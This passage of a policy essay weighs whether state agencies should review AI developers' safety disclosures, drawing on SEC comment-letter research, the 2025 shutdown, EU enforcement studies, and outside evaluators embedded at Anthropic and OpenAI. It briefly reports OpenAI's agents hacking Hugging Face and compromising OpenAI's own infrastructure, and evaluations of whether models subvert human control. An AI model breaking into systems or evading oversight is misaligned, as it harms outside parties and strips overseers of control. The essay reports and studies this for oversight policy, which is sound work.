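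Lack of money did not cause these cuts. The SEC asked Congress for the same total budget as the year before and said this was about $100 million more than it expected to need. The staff had left after the government offered early retirement and buyouts. The SEC recovers its budget from fees on securities transactions, much as New York and Illinois will charge AI developers. A secure source of funding therefore does not guarantee that an agency will keep the staff who read its filings.

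The SEC can probably still meet the three-year rule, which requires about 2,470 reviews a year for 7,400 companies. It had been doing 3,350 a year, about 880 more than the minimum, and it uses the extra reviews to return early to companies that look risky. If the total number of reviews fell by 10%, roughly in line with the program's staff losses, the SEC would still comply with the law, but the number of extra reviews would fall by more than a third, to about 550.

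By October 2025, a group of law professors who call themselves the Shadow SEC had described a "dramatic, and worrisome, decline" in comment letters that year and longer delays in sending them, *SEC Review* (2025) reported. They blamed the staff cuts. That is plausible, but the number of letters also depends on what the agency's leaders want staff to question, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the staff are reading.

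Software could make up for some of the lost staff. In 2022 a contractor recommended that the SEC use machine learning and artificial intelligence to help with assigning filings to staff, screening registration statements from companies that file repeatedly, and documenting reviews of annual reports. By June 2025 the SEC had taken some steps but was still considering many of the recommendations.

The inspector general's auditors surveyed employees in March 2025, and only 24 of 109 thought that software could automate any of the filing process. But when the auditors asked for more detail, 49 of the 91 who answered gave examples of tasks to automate, such as searching SEC systems for information about a company or calculating financial ratios. They wanted to keep people in charge of anything that needed professional judgment. AI tools were much weaker then, so employees might answer differently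 today.

### What the reviewers leave to others

The SEC does not approve companies, and its staff do not judge whether a deal is good or whether anyone should buy the shares. A company with a bad business plan can pass review as long as it describes the plan properly. The SEC also warns that a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete or accurate.

The reviewers also do not check the underlying facts, so in the terms used for AI filings, their work is substantive review without verification. One SEC employee described it to the Senate committee's staff as a "desk audit", limited to what an examiner can find without leaving the desk, such as the filing, news stories and analysts' reports. An examiner may ask a company to explain when it counts a sale as revenue, but will generally not check whether the company applied that policy to a particular sale. If the company lies about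 its revenue, a routine review may well miss it.

The SEC can work this way because other parts of the system do what its examiners cannot. Companies must hire outside auditors, who test a sample of the transactions behind the accounts. Common accounting standards give examiners a rule to cite and make unusual accounting easier to spot. The law also punishes material false statements, so a company that lies in its accounts risks further punishment if it repeats the lie in a letter to the SEC.

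Enron showed what happens when these supports fail. Its financial statements were inaccurate as far back as 1997. The SEC reviewed the 1997 report, but the staff's 15 comments had almost nothing to do with the fraud. An accounting professor who later read the report for the Senate committee's staff found it "murky" but saw no sign of fraud on its face. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had far better access and knew that some of the accounting was aggressive, but still certified the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, including $27 million for consulting rather than auditing.

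The committee's staff still saw some value in asking questions, even if the answers could not expose a lie. If Enron and Andersen had expected the SEC to demand a clear explanation of every unclear passage, they might have avoided deals they would not have wanted to explain. This is a reasonable argument for review as a deterrent, though the Enron case alone is not enough to test it.

The SEC also failed to follow up on a question its staff had examined closely. In June 1991 Enron asked whether the agency would object if a subsidiary changed how it recorded natural gas contracts. Under the new method, Enron would record the estimated value of all a contract's future profits when it was signed, rather than as the money came in over several years. SEC accountants exchanged at least eight letters with Enron and met its executives twice. In January 1992 they allowed the change starting that year.

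Twelve days later Enron wrote back that it would also apply the new method to its 1991 accounts, and that the effect on that year's earnings was not material. The SEC apparently never replied. Several officials had read Enron's request and asked sensible questions, but nobody was responsible for checking what Enron did afterward. The SEC had no procedure for reviewing whether Enron was using the method appropriately, or whether the method still suited the company as its business changed.

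### The 2025 shutdown

The SEC largely stopped reviewing share offerings in autumn 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. The SEC (2025) announced on 30 September that after 5:30 that evening its staff could not act on requests to bring offerings into effect until the agency had funding again. Companies could still file documents on EDGAR, but nobody was available to review them.

Before a company can complete a registered sale of securities, it needs an effective registration statement, which describes the business and the securities on offer. By law, the statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing. Companies normally prevent this by adding a clause called a delaying amendment, which postpones the date until the SEC is ready. They accept the delay partly because the SEC can otherwise try to stop an offering whose documents are deficient. By default, then, a filing takes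 effect even if nobody reads it, and the SEC's usual practice of commenting first depends on companies agreeing to wait.

During the shutdown a company could leave out the clause and let the 20 days run. This was awkward at first for companies going public, which had to file their final share price and then wait 20 days while the market moved. On 9 October the SEC's staff let them leave out the price, as Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025) explains. Cleary Gottlieb's *Taking the Plunge* (2025) reports that by 11 November companies were turning to the automatic route, with public support from the SEC's leaders and some cooperation from the stock exchanges.

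Some checks remained in place. Nasdaq said it would list a company that had already cleared the SEC's comments, LexBlog (2025) reported, which gave an advantage to companies that had nearly finished a review before October. The SEC's guidance after the shutdown also repeated that companies were liable for material errors and omissions even if their statements took effect automatically, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). Investors could still sue over a misleading document, but they bought without SEC staff having had the chance to question it first.

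Companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown, according to SEC guidance reproduced in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025). That figure does not show how many of them sold securities without a review. Some companies kept the delaying amendment and waited. Even in a normal month, the SEC would not have selected every filing for review.

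The clearest measured effect of the shutdown was delay. *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (2026) reported that, according to SEC staff at a March 2026 conference, more than 1,000 registration statements had piled up by the time the government reopened on 13 November. Companies filing their first registration statements were then waiting about 70 days for comments, which the SEC normally aims to send within about 30. It will take longer to establish whether the unreviewed filings contained more errors, because corrections and investor lawsuits can come years after an offering.

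## What regulatory review has been shown to change

When a regulator questions a company's filing, the company often corrects it, and some of its competitors revise theirs too. Investors also seem to trust the company's accounts more afterwards, at least when the regulator publishes its questions. Almost all of this evidence comes from financial reporting, and most of it from SEC comment letters. There is no comparable research on AI safety disclosures, because the laws requiring them are too new.

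None of these studies is an experiment. A regulator could in principle review a randomly chosen half of all companies and compare them with the rest a few years later, but the SEC chooses some companies partly because they look risky. Researchers therefore have to find other comparisons, some of which are much better than others.

### What companies correct after a letter

*Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017) examined what SEC staff asked in their letters to companies and how the exchanges ended. Nearly half of the comments concerned how companies had applied accounting rules or reported and disclosed their results. In more than 17% of cases, the company amended its filing immediately, often revising the financial statements or their footnotes.

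The 17% understates how often a letter changed something, because it leaves out companies that agreed to change only their next filing. But it covers only reviews that produced a letter, and many reviews end without one, so it is not a success rate for all reviews.

Johnston and Petacchi also checked how investors behaved once the exchange was over. They looked at the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the price at which a dealer will buy a share and the higher price at which the dealer will sell it. Part of that gap protects the dealer against customers who know more about the company, and that part shrank. They also estimated the earnings response coefficient, which is *b* in this equation:

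change in share price = a + b × earnings surprise

The surprise is the difference between the profit a company announces and the profit investors expected. After the letters, *b* rose, meaning that investors reacted more strongly to the same surprise, presumably because they found the figures more believable.

Companies did not start volunteering more information after a letter, which rules out one other explanation for these gains. It is harder to rule out that they would have improved anyway. The SEC tends to review companies at a bad moment, such as after a correction or a sharp swing in the share price, and some would have fixed their accounts without a letter.

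*Reviewing the SEC's Review Process* (Cassell, Dreher and Myers, 2013) studied letters the SEC sent companies about their annual reports. Companies were more likely to receive one if they were complex or unprofitable, had weak governance or used a small audit firm. Among companies that received a letter, smaller ones and clients of small audit firms were more likely to restate (correct) results they had already published. This suggests that SEC staff find real weak spots, although they may also look harder at companies like these.

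Cassell and colleagues found that comments about accounting took companies the most effort to resolve, largely because questions about classification and fair value took longer. Fair value is an estimate of what an asset would sell for, and many assets have no recent sale to check the estimate against. Most interesting questions about AI safety also require judgment, so an agency that asks them should expect slow exchanges.

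### When a competitor gets the letter

A single letter can change the filings of companies that never received one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, looked at the part of the annual report in which a company describes its main risks. They measured how much each company rewrote this text from one year to the next. A standard tool for this is cosine similarity, which treats each year's text as a list of word frequencies, A and B, and calculates

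similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The result is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

Companies that had received no SEC comment letter rewrote more of their risk section if the SEC had commented on the risk section of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. When the SEC had commented on the leader's section, the other companies also wrote more about their own circumstances. Brown and colleagues measured this by removing language common to the industry or the whole market and counting what was left. The companies that became more specific were then less likely to receive SEC comments on their own risk sections.

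A new danger facing the whole industry could explain some of this. If a drought threatened every food company, the SEC might question the largest one about it while the others were already rewriting their risk sections. More specific text also isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, the finding matters for a small agency, because one good question to a leading company may improve several filings.

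An SEC comment letter to one company can also affect other clients of the same audit firm. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters through Audit Firms* (Bills, Cating and colleagues, 2025) examined companies whose goodwill had probably lost value but which had received no SEC comment about it. Goodwill is the amount by which the price of an acquired company exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. These companies were more likely to write the goodwill down if another client of their audit firm had received such a comment.

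### Private letters and public ones

Until it announced in 2004 that it would publish its letters, the SEC released them only in response to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort*, a 2024 paper on the SEC's reviewers, cites research by Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) on how publication affected companies' reporting. They requested the older letters and compiled a set covering annual reports from 1998 through 2013.

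For each company they compared the earnings response coefficient in the 360 days before a review began with the 360 days after. They then compared the change for public reviews with the change for private ones:

effect of publication = (after − before, public) − (after − before, private)

The coefficient rose by about 10% after public reviews but did not clearly change after private ones. After public reviews, companies were also less likely to restate and relied less on accounting adjustments that give managers room for judgment. The coefficient rose more at companies with more long-term institutional investors, who have the most reason to read the letters, and after letters that raised more substantive issues.

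This result weakens the case for reviewing filings in confidence. The private letters came from the same agency under the same disclosure rules, yet investors did not clearly trust the figures more afterwards. However, the private reviews took place earlier than the public ones, and companies faced stricter audits in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Comparing each company with itself removes steady differences between the two periods, but reviews may have started to work better for reasons other than publication.

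Publication might also have made the SEC's staff more careful, but the evidence is mixed. After publication began, they wrote shorter letters on fewer financial reporting topics, but more supervisors took part. *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* gives two reasons to expect no extra effort. Reviewers already knew that someone might request their letters, and inspectors in some consumer markets have become more lenient to avoid confrontation when their findings were public.

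### When reviewers are busy

SEC staff have a predictable rush each year because more than 70% of companies end their financial year in December. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) found that busy staff send fewer letters, take longer to send them, and concentrate on the most severe violations. It found no evidence that they miss more of the serious problems when busy.

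Unexpected work seems to harm reviews more. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, studied surges in filings for share offerings and acquisitions. The SEC cannot predict these filings, and the companies that submit them are waiting to close a deal. When the filings took more staff time than expected, the quality of comment letters about annual reports fell.

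These results are compatible because an office can plan for a busy spring by deciding in advance which filings to examine lightly, but a sudden wave of urgent filings takes staff away from whatever they were reading. Gunny and Hermis's reassuring result is also limited because they could not count serious problems that nobody discovered.

The decline in comment letters reported in *SEC Review* in 2025 may therefore have weakened review less than its size would imply, if the staff dropped the trivial comments first. But a busy season lasts only a few months, whereas the employees who took buyouts are gone for good. Neither study can show how well the SEC would choose its priorities after several years with fewer people.

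### The same rules with and without new enforcement

All the comment-letter studies examine an agency that already reviews filings. The closest test of moving from passive to active review comes from countries that adopted the same accounting rules at about the same time. Some of these countries also began checking whether companies followed the rules.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, studied the switch to International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). A European Union (EU) regulation required most listed companies to use these standards for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2005. It also required governments to ensure compliance but did not specify how. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK substantially strengthened enforcement at about the same time. Norway is outside the EU but follows its financial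 market rules.

The UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel acted mainly on complaints until 2004, when it began choosing which accounts to review. By April 2005 it was selecting them by risk and at random. It then reviewed 200 to 300 reports a year, from about 15% of listed companies. Finland had not enforced accounting standards before 2005. Germany's new panel reviewed about 130 companies in each of its first two years and found errors in roughly a third of them.

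Christensen and colleagues measured the effect by looking at market liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a company's shares. If investors trust published accounts, they worry less that the other party to a trade knows something they don't, and the bid-ask spread narrows. The data covered 56 countries between 2001 and 2009, with 613,752 observations, each for one company in one quarter.

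They first compared all companies that had to adopt IFRS with companies elsewhere, and found no significant improvement overall. When they separated the EU from other adopting countries, liquidity had improved only in the EU. They then split the EU countries by whether enforcement had changed, using a model that in simplified form is

log(trading cost) = β₁ × (EU, new rules and new enforcement) + β₂ × (EU, new rules only) + β₃ × (new rules outside the EU) + controls

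The model controls for company size, trading frequency, share volatility, and shocks that hit a group of countries in the same quarter. Only β₁ showed a significant improvement. Its two main estimates for the combined liquidity measure were −0.259 and −0.195. Because the model uses logarithms, these equal changes of −23% (e^−0.259 − 1) and −18% (e^−0.195 − 1). The average company's investors saved between about $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs, depending on the measure.

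Good governance alone does not seem to explain the result in the five countries, though all five are well governed. Most of the tests found no improvement in other well-governed countries that adopted IFRS without a big change in enforcement. Australia, for instance, had long had an enforcement system similar to the UK's. It adopted IFRS without changing that system, and its companies' shares became no easier to trade.

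The most persuasive evidence comes from companies that had chosen to use IFRS before it became compulsory. Their accounting rules barely changed in 2005, but enforcement changed in the five countries. Early adopters there saw liquidity improve by about as much as companies new to IFRS did, while early adopters in the rest of the EU saw no improvement. The last comparison used countries where IFRS adoption and the change in enforcement came at different times, including Japan, which tightened enforcement without adopting IFRS.

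| Companies | New accounting rules | New enforcement | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, all companies that used IFRS | Yes, for most | Yes | 18–23% better |
| Five countries, early adopters only | No, already using them | Yes | Better, by a similar amount |
| Rest of the EU, when IFRS became compulsory | Yes | No | No clear change |
| Other countries, when IFRS became compulsory | Yes | No | No clear change |
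| IFRS countries that tightened enforcement at another time | Not at that time | Yes | About 16% better |
| Japan | No | Yes | About 15% better |

The results fit the view that enforcement made the difference, but they do not isolate the effect of regulators reading the disclosures, because governments introduced reviews together with stronger penalties, more staff and wider powers. Germany also tightened its audit rules. Christensen and colleagues used proactive review mainly as a sign that a country's enforcement had changed substantially, and they acknowledged that deciding which changes counted was partly subjective. The countries also chose to make these changes, so the same changes might have less effect where a government adopts them reluctantly.

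In a published reply, *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, Barth and Israeli (2013) argued that the same evidence shows both the standards and the enforcement are necessary. They pointed out that the largest gains came when a country changed both. Japan counts against the claim that IFRS itself is necessary, but Japanese companies already followed detailed national accounting rules, so the comparison can't show what enforcement would achieve without common rules.

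### Costs and unwelcome effects

The companies that bear the cost of regulatory review may not be the ones whose reporting improves. *Proactive financial reporting enforcement* (Florou, Morricone and Pope, 2020) examined the UK's move to proactive review. Audit fees rose temporarily, mainly on the Alternative Investment Market, London's lightly regulated market for smaller companies, and especially at companies in financial trouble or with weak governance. Accounting became more cautious mostly on the main market, where companies already had stronger reasons to report well.

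A comment letter can also help insiders, because executives know what the SEC has asked weeks before the public does. *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters*, Li's review of the research, lists increased insider trading and higher audit fees among the letters' unintended effects. Insider selling rises before the letters are published, particularly at companies that many investors are already betting against, and share prices drift down afterwards.

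Companies can also learn to write text that avoids questions. Research covered by Li found that the SEC was less likely to comment on risk sections with more standardized wording. Courts were also less likely to fault long, unspecific warnings when companies relied on them as a legal defense. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has some reason to make its disclosures longer and less specific, which is the opposite of what Brown and colleagues saw after the SEC questioned an industry leader.

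A company could easily become more specific about a subject the SEC has just raised and remain vague about everything else, so length is a poor measure of success. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal found that companies wrote longer explanations after public reviews and took this, together with the fall in restatements, as a sign of better reporting. On its own, longer text could just as well mean that lawyers had added pages without making the disclosure more informative.

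### Which findings carry over to AI safety disclosures?

AI developers differ from listed companies in ways that undermine some of these findings and barely affect others. The most obvious difference is that there are far fewer of them, so researchers will never be able to compare hundreds of reviewed and unreviewed filings, but reviewing the filings is much easier. Iceland had fewer than ten listed companies when it began reviewing accounts in September 2005. It assigned one reviewer, added a second a year later, and by 2007 was making companies restate their accounts. Christensen and colleagues had no Icelandic trading data from before 2007, so they could not measure whether the reviews helped investors.

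The effect on competitors could be stronger in AI, because almost every frontier developer is a close rival of the others, but only if those rivals can see the regulator's questions. An agency could publish its letters about frameworks and transparency reports, which are already public. Publishing letters about incident reports or internal-use summaries would reveal confidential material, though the agency could issue general guidance based on those documents. The auditor effect mostly disappears, because developers do not yet share a small group of established safety auditors. That could change from 2028 if several developers hire the same firm for Illinois's compulsory audits.

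The findings about busy reviewers apply well to AI disclosures because they depend on staff and deadlines rather than on accounting. If three developers reported incidents in the same week, Cal OES would have to review those reports and could put off the internal-use summaries indefinitely. Unexpected events could also disrupt a two-person office inside an emergency agency more easily than the SEC, since one large wildfire could occupy the whole agency.

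The lack of settled standards is a bigger problem. SEC staff can cite accounting rules, but an official reading an AI framework can cite only the statutory list of topics and the company's own promises. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is or how strong its safeguards should be. The official could still effectively question missing topics, unclear wording and broken promises. But if the official wrote to a developer that its danger threshold was too high, the developer could resist much more easily.

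The research on risk sections is more relevant to AI safety disclosures than the research on accounts, because companies write both risk sections and safety disclosures largely in their own words. The international comparison is less helpful, since even Japan had detailed accounting rules to enforce. Barth and Israeli may have overstated the need for IFRS, but their broader point raises a serious problem for AI. A state that hired reviewers without adopting common standards would be trying something that none of these studies tested.

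AI filings also have not been audited before regulators review them. An SEC question may prompt both a company's managers and its outside auditor to recheck a filing, but if an official asks the fictional Northfield how it knows that its agent did no harm, only Northfield rechecks the answer. It may investigate properly or send a more polished version of the same answer. Review should therefore still lead developers to fix vague or contradictory statements, but it is much less likely to expose false ones. The fall in restatements also has no real equivalent for AI filings, because a company restates only after someone has shown that a figure was wrong.

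Nobody could test directly whether review prevents the rare disasters the AI laws are aimed at. Suppose eight developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and reviewing their filings halved that risk. The expected time between catastrophes would grow from 12.5 years to 25. That would be an enormous benefit, but neither several decades without a catastrophe nor one early catastrophe would settle whether review had worked. The accounting studies don't settle it either, since they measure ordinary improvements across many companies and none of them shows that review prevents a scandal like Enron.

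Share prices can't show whether reviewing AI safety disclosures makes people safer. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be shareholders. The 10% rise in the earnings response coefficient and the 18–23% improvement in liquidity therefore have no AI equivalent. An agency could instead count how often its questions led a developer to revise a document, and record whether the revision contained a specific commitment or only more text. These would be modest measures of whether companies responded, and they would not show that anyone was safer.

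Duro, Heese and Ormazabal found a clear benefit from the SEC's letters only when investors could read the questions in them. This is the most worrying finding for the confidential filings, because no investor, customer or journalist will see what Cal OES asks about an internal-use summary. Private review may still help if the official who reads the summary can act on it, for instance by alerting the Attorney General or another agency. But without publicity to make a developer take the questions seriously, private review would depend more on the agency's power to demand answers, and none of the three state laws clearly gives it that power.

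## Auditors, watchdogs and whistleblowers as readers in the agency's place

Agencies may not need to read AI safety disclosures if others already read them better. Anyone can download a developer's framework, and universities, watchdog groups and rival labs employ far more AI specialists than Cal OES, which asked for two positions to run its whole system. California's legislators have accepted part of this argument. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, *AB 1405* (2025), called qualified independent auditors crucial given the "limited resources and expertise of state government".

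Agency review could even mislead people. If an official closed the file on a weak framework after finding that it covered all ten required topics, the company could truthfully tell its customers that the state had reviewed its safety plan, whereas a watchdog would have published its criticisms.

The gap in expertise need not last, because a state can hire experts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that Michael Chen, one of the thirteen people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing laws like SB 53, now works at Cal OES. But companies hire from the same small pool. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write the guide, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

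How well outsiders can replace an agency depends mostly on the type of disclosure. They do best with the documents that companies publish.

### Graders of public documents

The AI Safety Index is the best-known set of grades for AI companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the summer 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on seven companies, mostly from public documents, and organized it into 33 indicators. A panel of outside experts graded each company in six areas, including its safety framework. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

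The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by university researchers, measures only whether a company discloses particular facts about its models. In 2024 major companies averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of their models once in use, according to Mondaq. The transparency index resembles a completeness check, while the AI Safety Index is closer to a substantive review. The AI Safety Index's letter grades depend more on the panel's judgment, and a different panel might have graded more generously.

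Both gradings predate SB 53. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* graded the law rather than the companies. It rated SB 53's transparency "partial" because the law produces plenty of disclosure but includes no check that anyone understands it. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had broken its own framework came closer to a compliance check, though only for one company.

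These readers can spot missing topics in a published framework, compare companies and notice when a new version drops a promise. But they cannot make a company reply, and some companies did not return a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute. Outsiders also can't see the passages a developer has redacted or the test results behind its claims.

An agency would have some of the same problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could comply by writing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. An official could only confirm that such a framework was legal, while an outside panel could give it an F, which would probably embarrass the company more. The case for an agency review duty is therefore weakest for frameworks and transparency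 reports. The state would mainly gain a reader who checks every covered company, including obscure ones that no watchdog follows, and whose questions are harder to ignore.

### Auditors and the readers of their reports

Even a careful reading of a framework cannot show whether the company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The group expected the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. It wanted third parties to check companies' claims, and agencies to have the power to set standards.

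The usual reply is that audits certify little before standards exist. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California senators in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. Anthropic favored outside testing but had made a similar point in 2024. The company wrote that it was not obvious what standards auditors should apply, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype.

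This objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but much weaker against one who checks whether a company keeps its promises. If the fictional company Northfield promises in its framework that staff will check agent logs every day, an auditor can ask for the records of those checks without relying on an industry standard, but could not determine whether daily checks were enough.

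California has started to build an AI auditing profession before requiring any company to hire an auditor. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, and ordered agencies to fast-track them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The version that senators analyzed in 2025 barred auditors from having any financial interest in the audited company beyond the fee, and from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. That version applied only to audits required by another state law, and no such law existed at the time.

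SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, under which a seven-member commission, including two members from AI businesses, would have written two kinds of standards. Minimum standards would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded the legal requirements. Only auditors with proven expertise in the advanced standards could have become verification organizations. The July version did not make a company liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

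In November, California's Government Operations Agency proposed the missing obligation in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations it prepared with four outside experts and in consultation with Cal OES. According to Governor Gavin Newsom, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Auditors would therefore examine unreleased models, which transparency reports do not cover. Newsom leaves office in January, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation.

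An audit produces another document that someone has to read. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, the auditor gave the report to the audited company. The auditor could disclose confidential information to a regulator in response to an official inquiry, so an official first had to know there was something to ask about. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report of a yearly audit on request, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Illinois officials will receive redacted audit reports starting in 2028 but won't be required to read them.

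In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a better arrangement, in which evaluators would read a developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff and publish their own review. The review would cover the rigor of the report, whether the redactions in the public version were justified and any key claims the evaluators disputed. Readers would then learn what an informed outsider thought of the redacted parts without seeing them. But a published warning has little effect if no official has to respond. New York City's experience with hiring software also suggests that officials need expertise to judge an audit.

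Letting companies choose their own auditors is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Without one, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

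The federal government is also relying on company-chosen auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Common standards may not be ready. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

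### What companies let evaluators see

An outside evaluator can investigate only what the company agrees to show. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the scope statement that beSpacific (2026) reproduced. They published their findings in late August.

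OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the terms excluded most questions about the company's own conduct:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and mostly the last week of that period, which left out the irregular activity that Mission Local dated to May.
- Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as was the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
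- The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.
- They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming its claims was also out of scope, according to Redwood Research.

These limits let the investigators study what the agents did, but not what OpenAI knew and when. An official would need that information to enforce California's reporting deadline.

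#### The embedded assessors

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require redactions of certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

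OpenAI followed a month later with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for defining each project's scope, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects.

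| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and length** | Six people; no end date in the announcement | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Scoped to the project | Scoped to the project |
| **Subject** | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception |
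| **Publication** | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concluded that the pilot fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

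By 4 December, Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could issue this warning because it had negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its investigation. Without that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive investigation for a reassuring one.

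Broader access does not guarantee a fuller public report. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and roughly fifteen interviews. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment on the central points. A government reader bound by confidentiality could examine the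 same evidence without passing it to competitors, though none of the three state AI laws entitles an official to see it.

METR's work also shows why someone should read a company's private and public documents together. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but people who read only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

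According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), critics have also attacked several evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. These ties do not show that any of the evaluators' findings are wrong. But voters can't replace a nonprofit's leadership, and a company with no legal duty to admit evaluators can stop inviting those it dislikes.

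### What employees can report

Whistleblowers can report problems without being asked. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not forbid or punish disclosures by these employees to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules.

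Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The company has to send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

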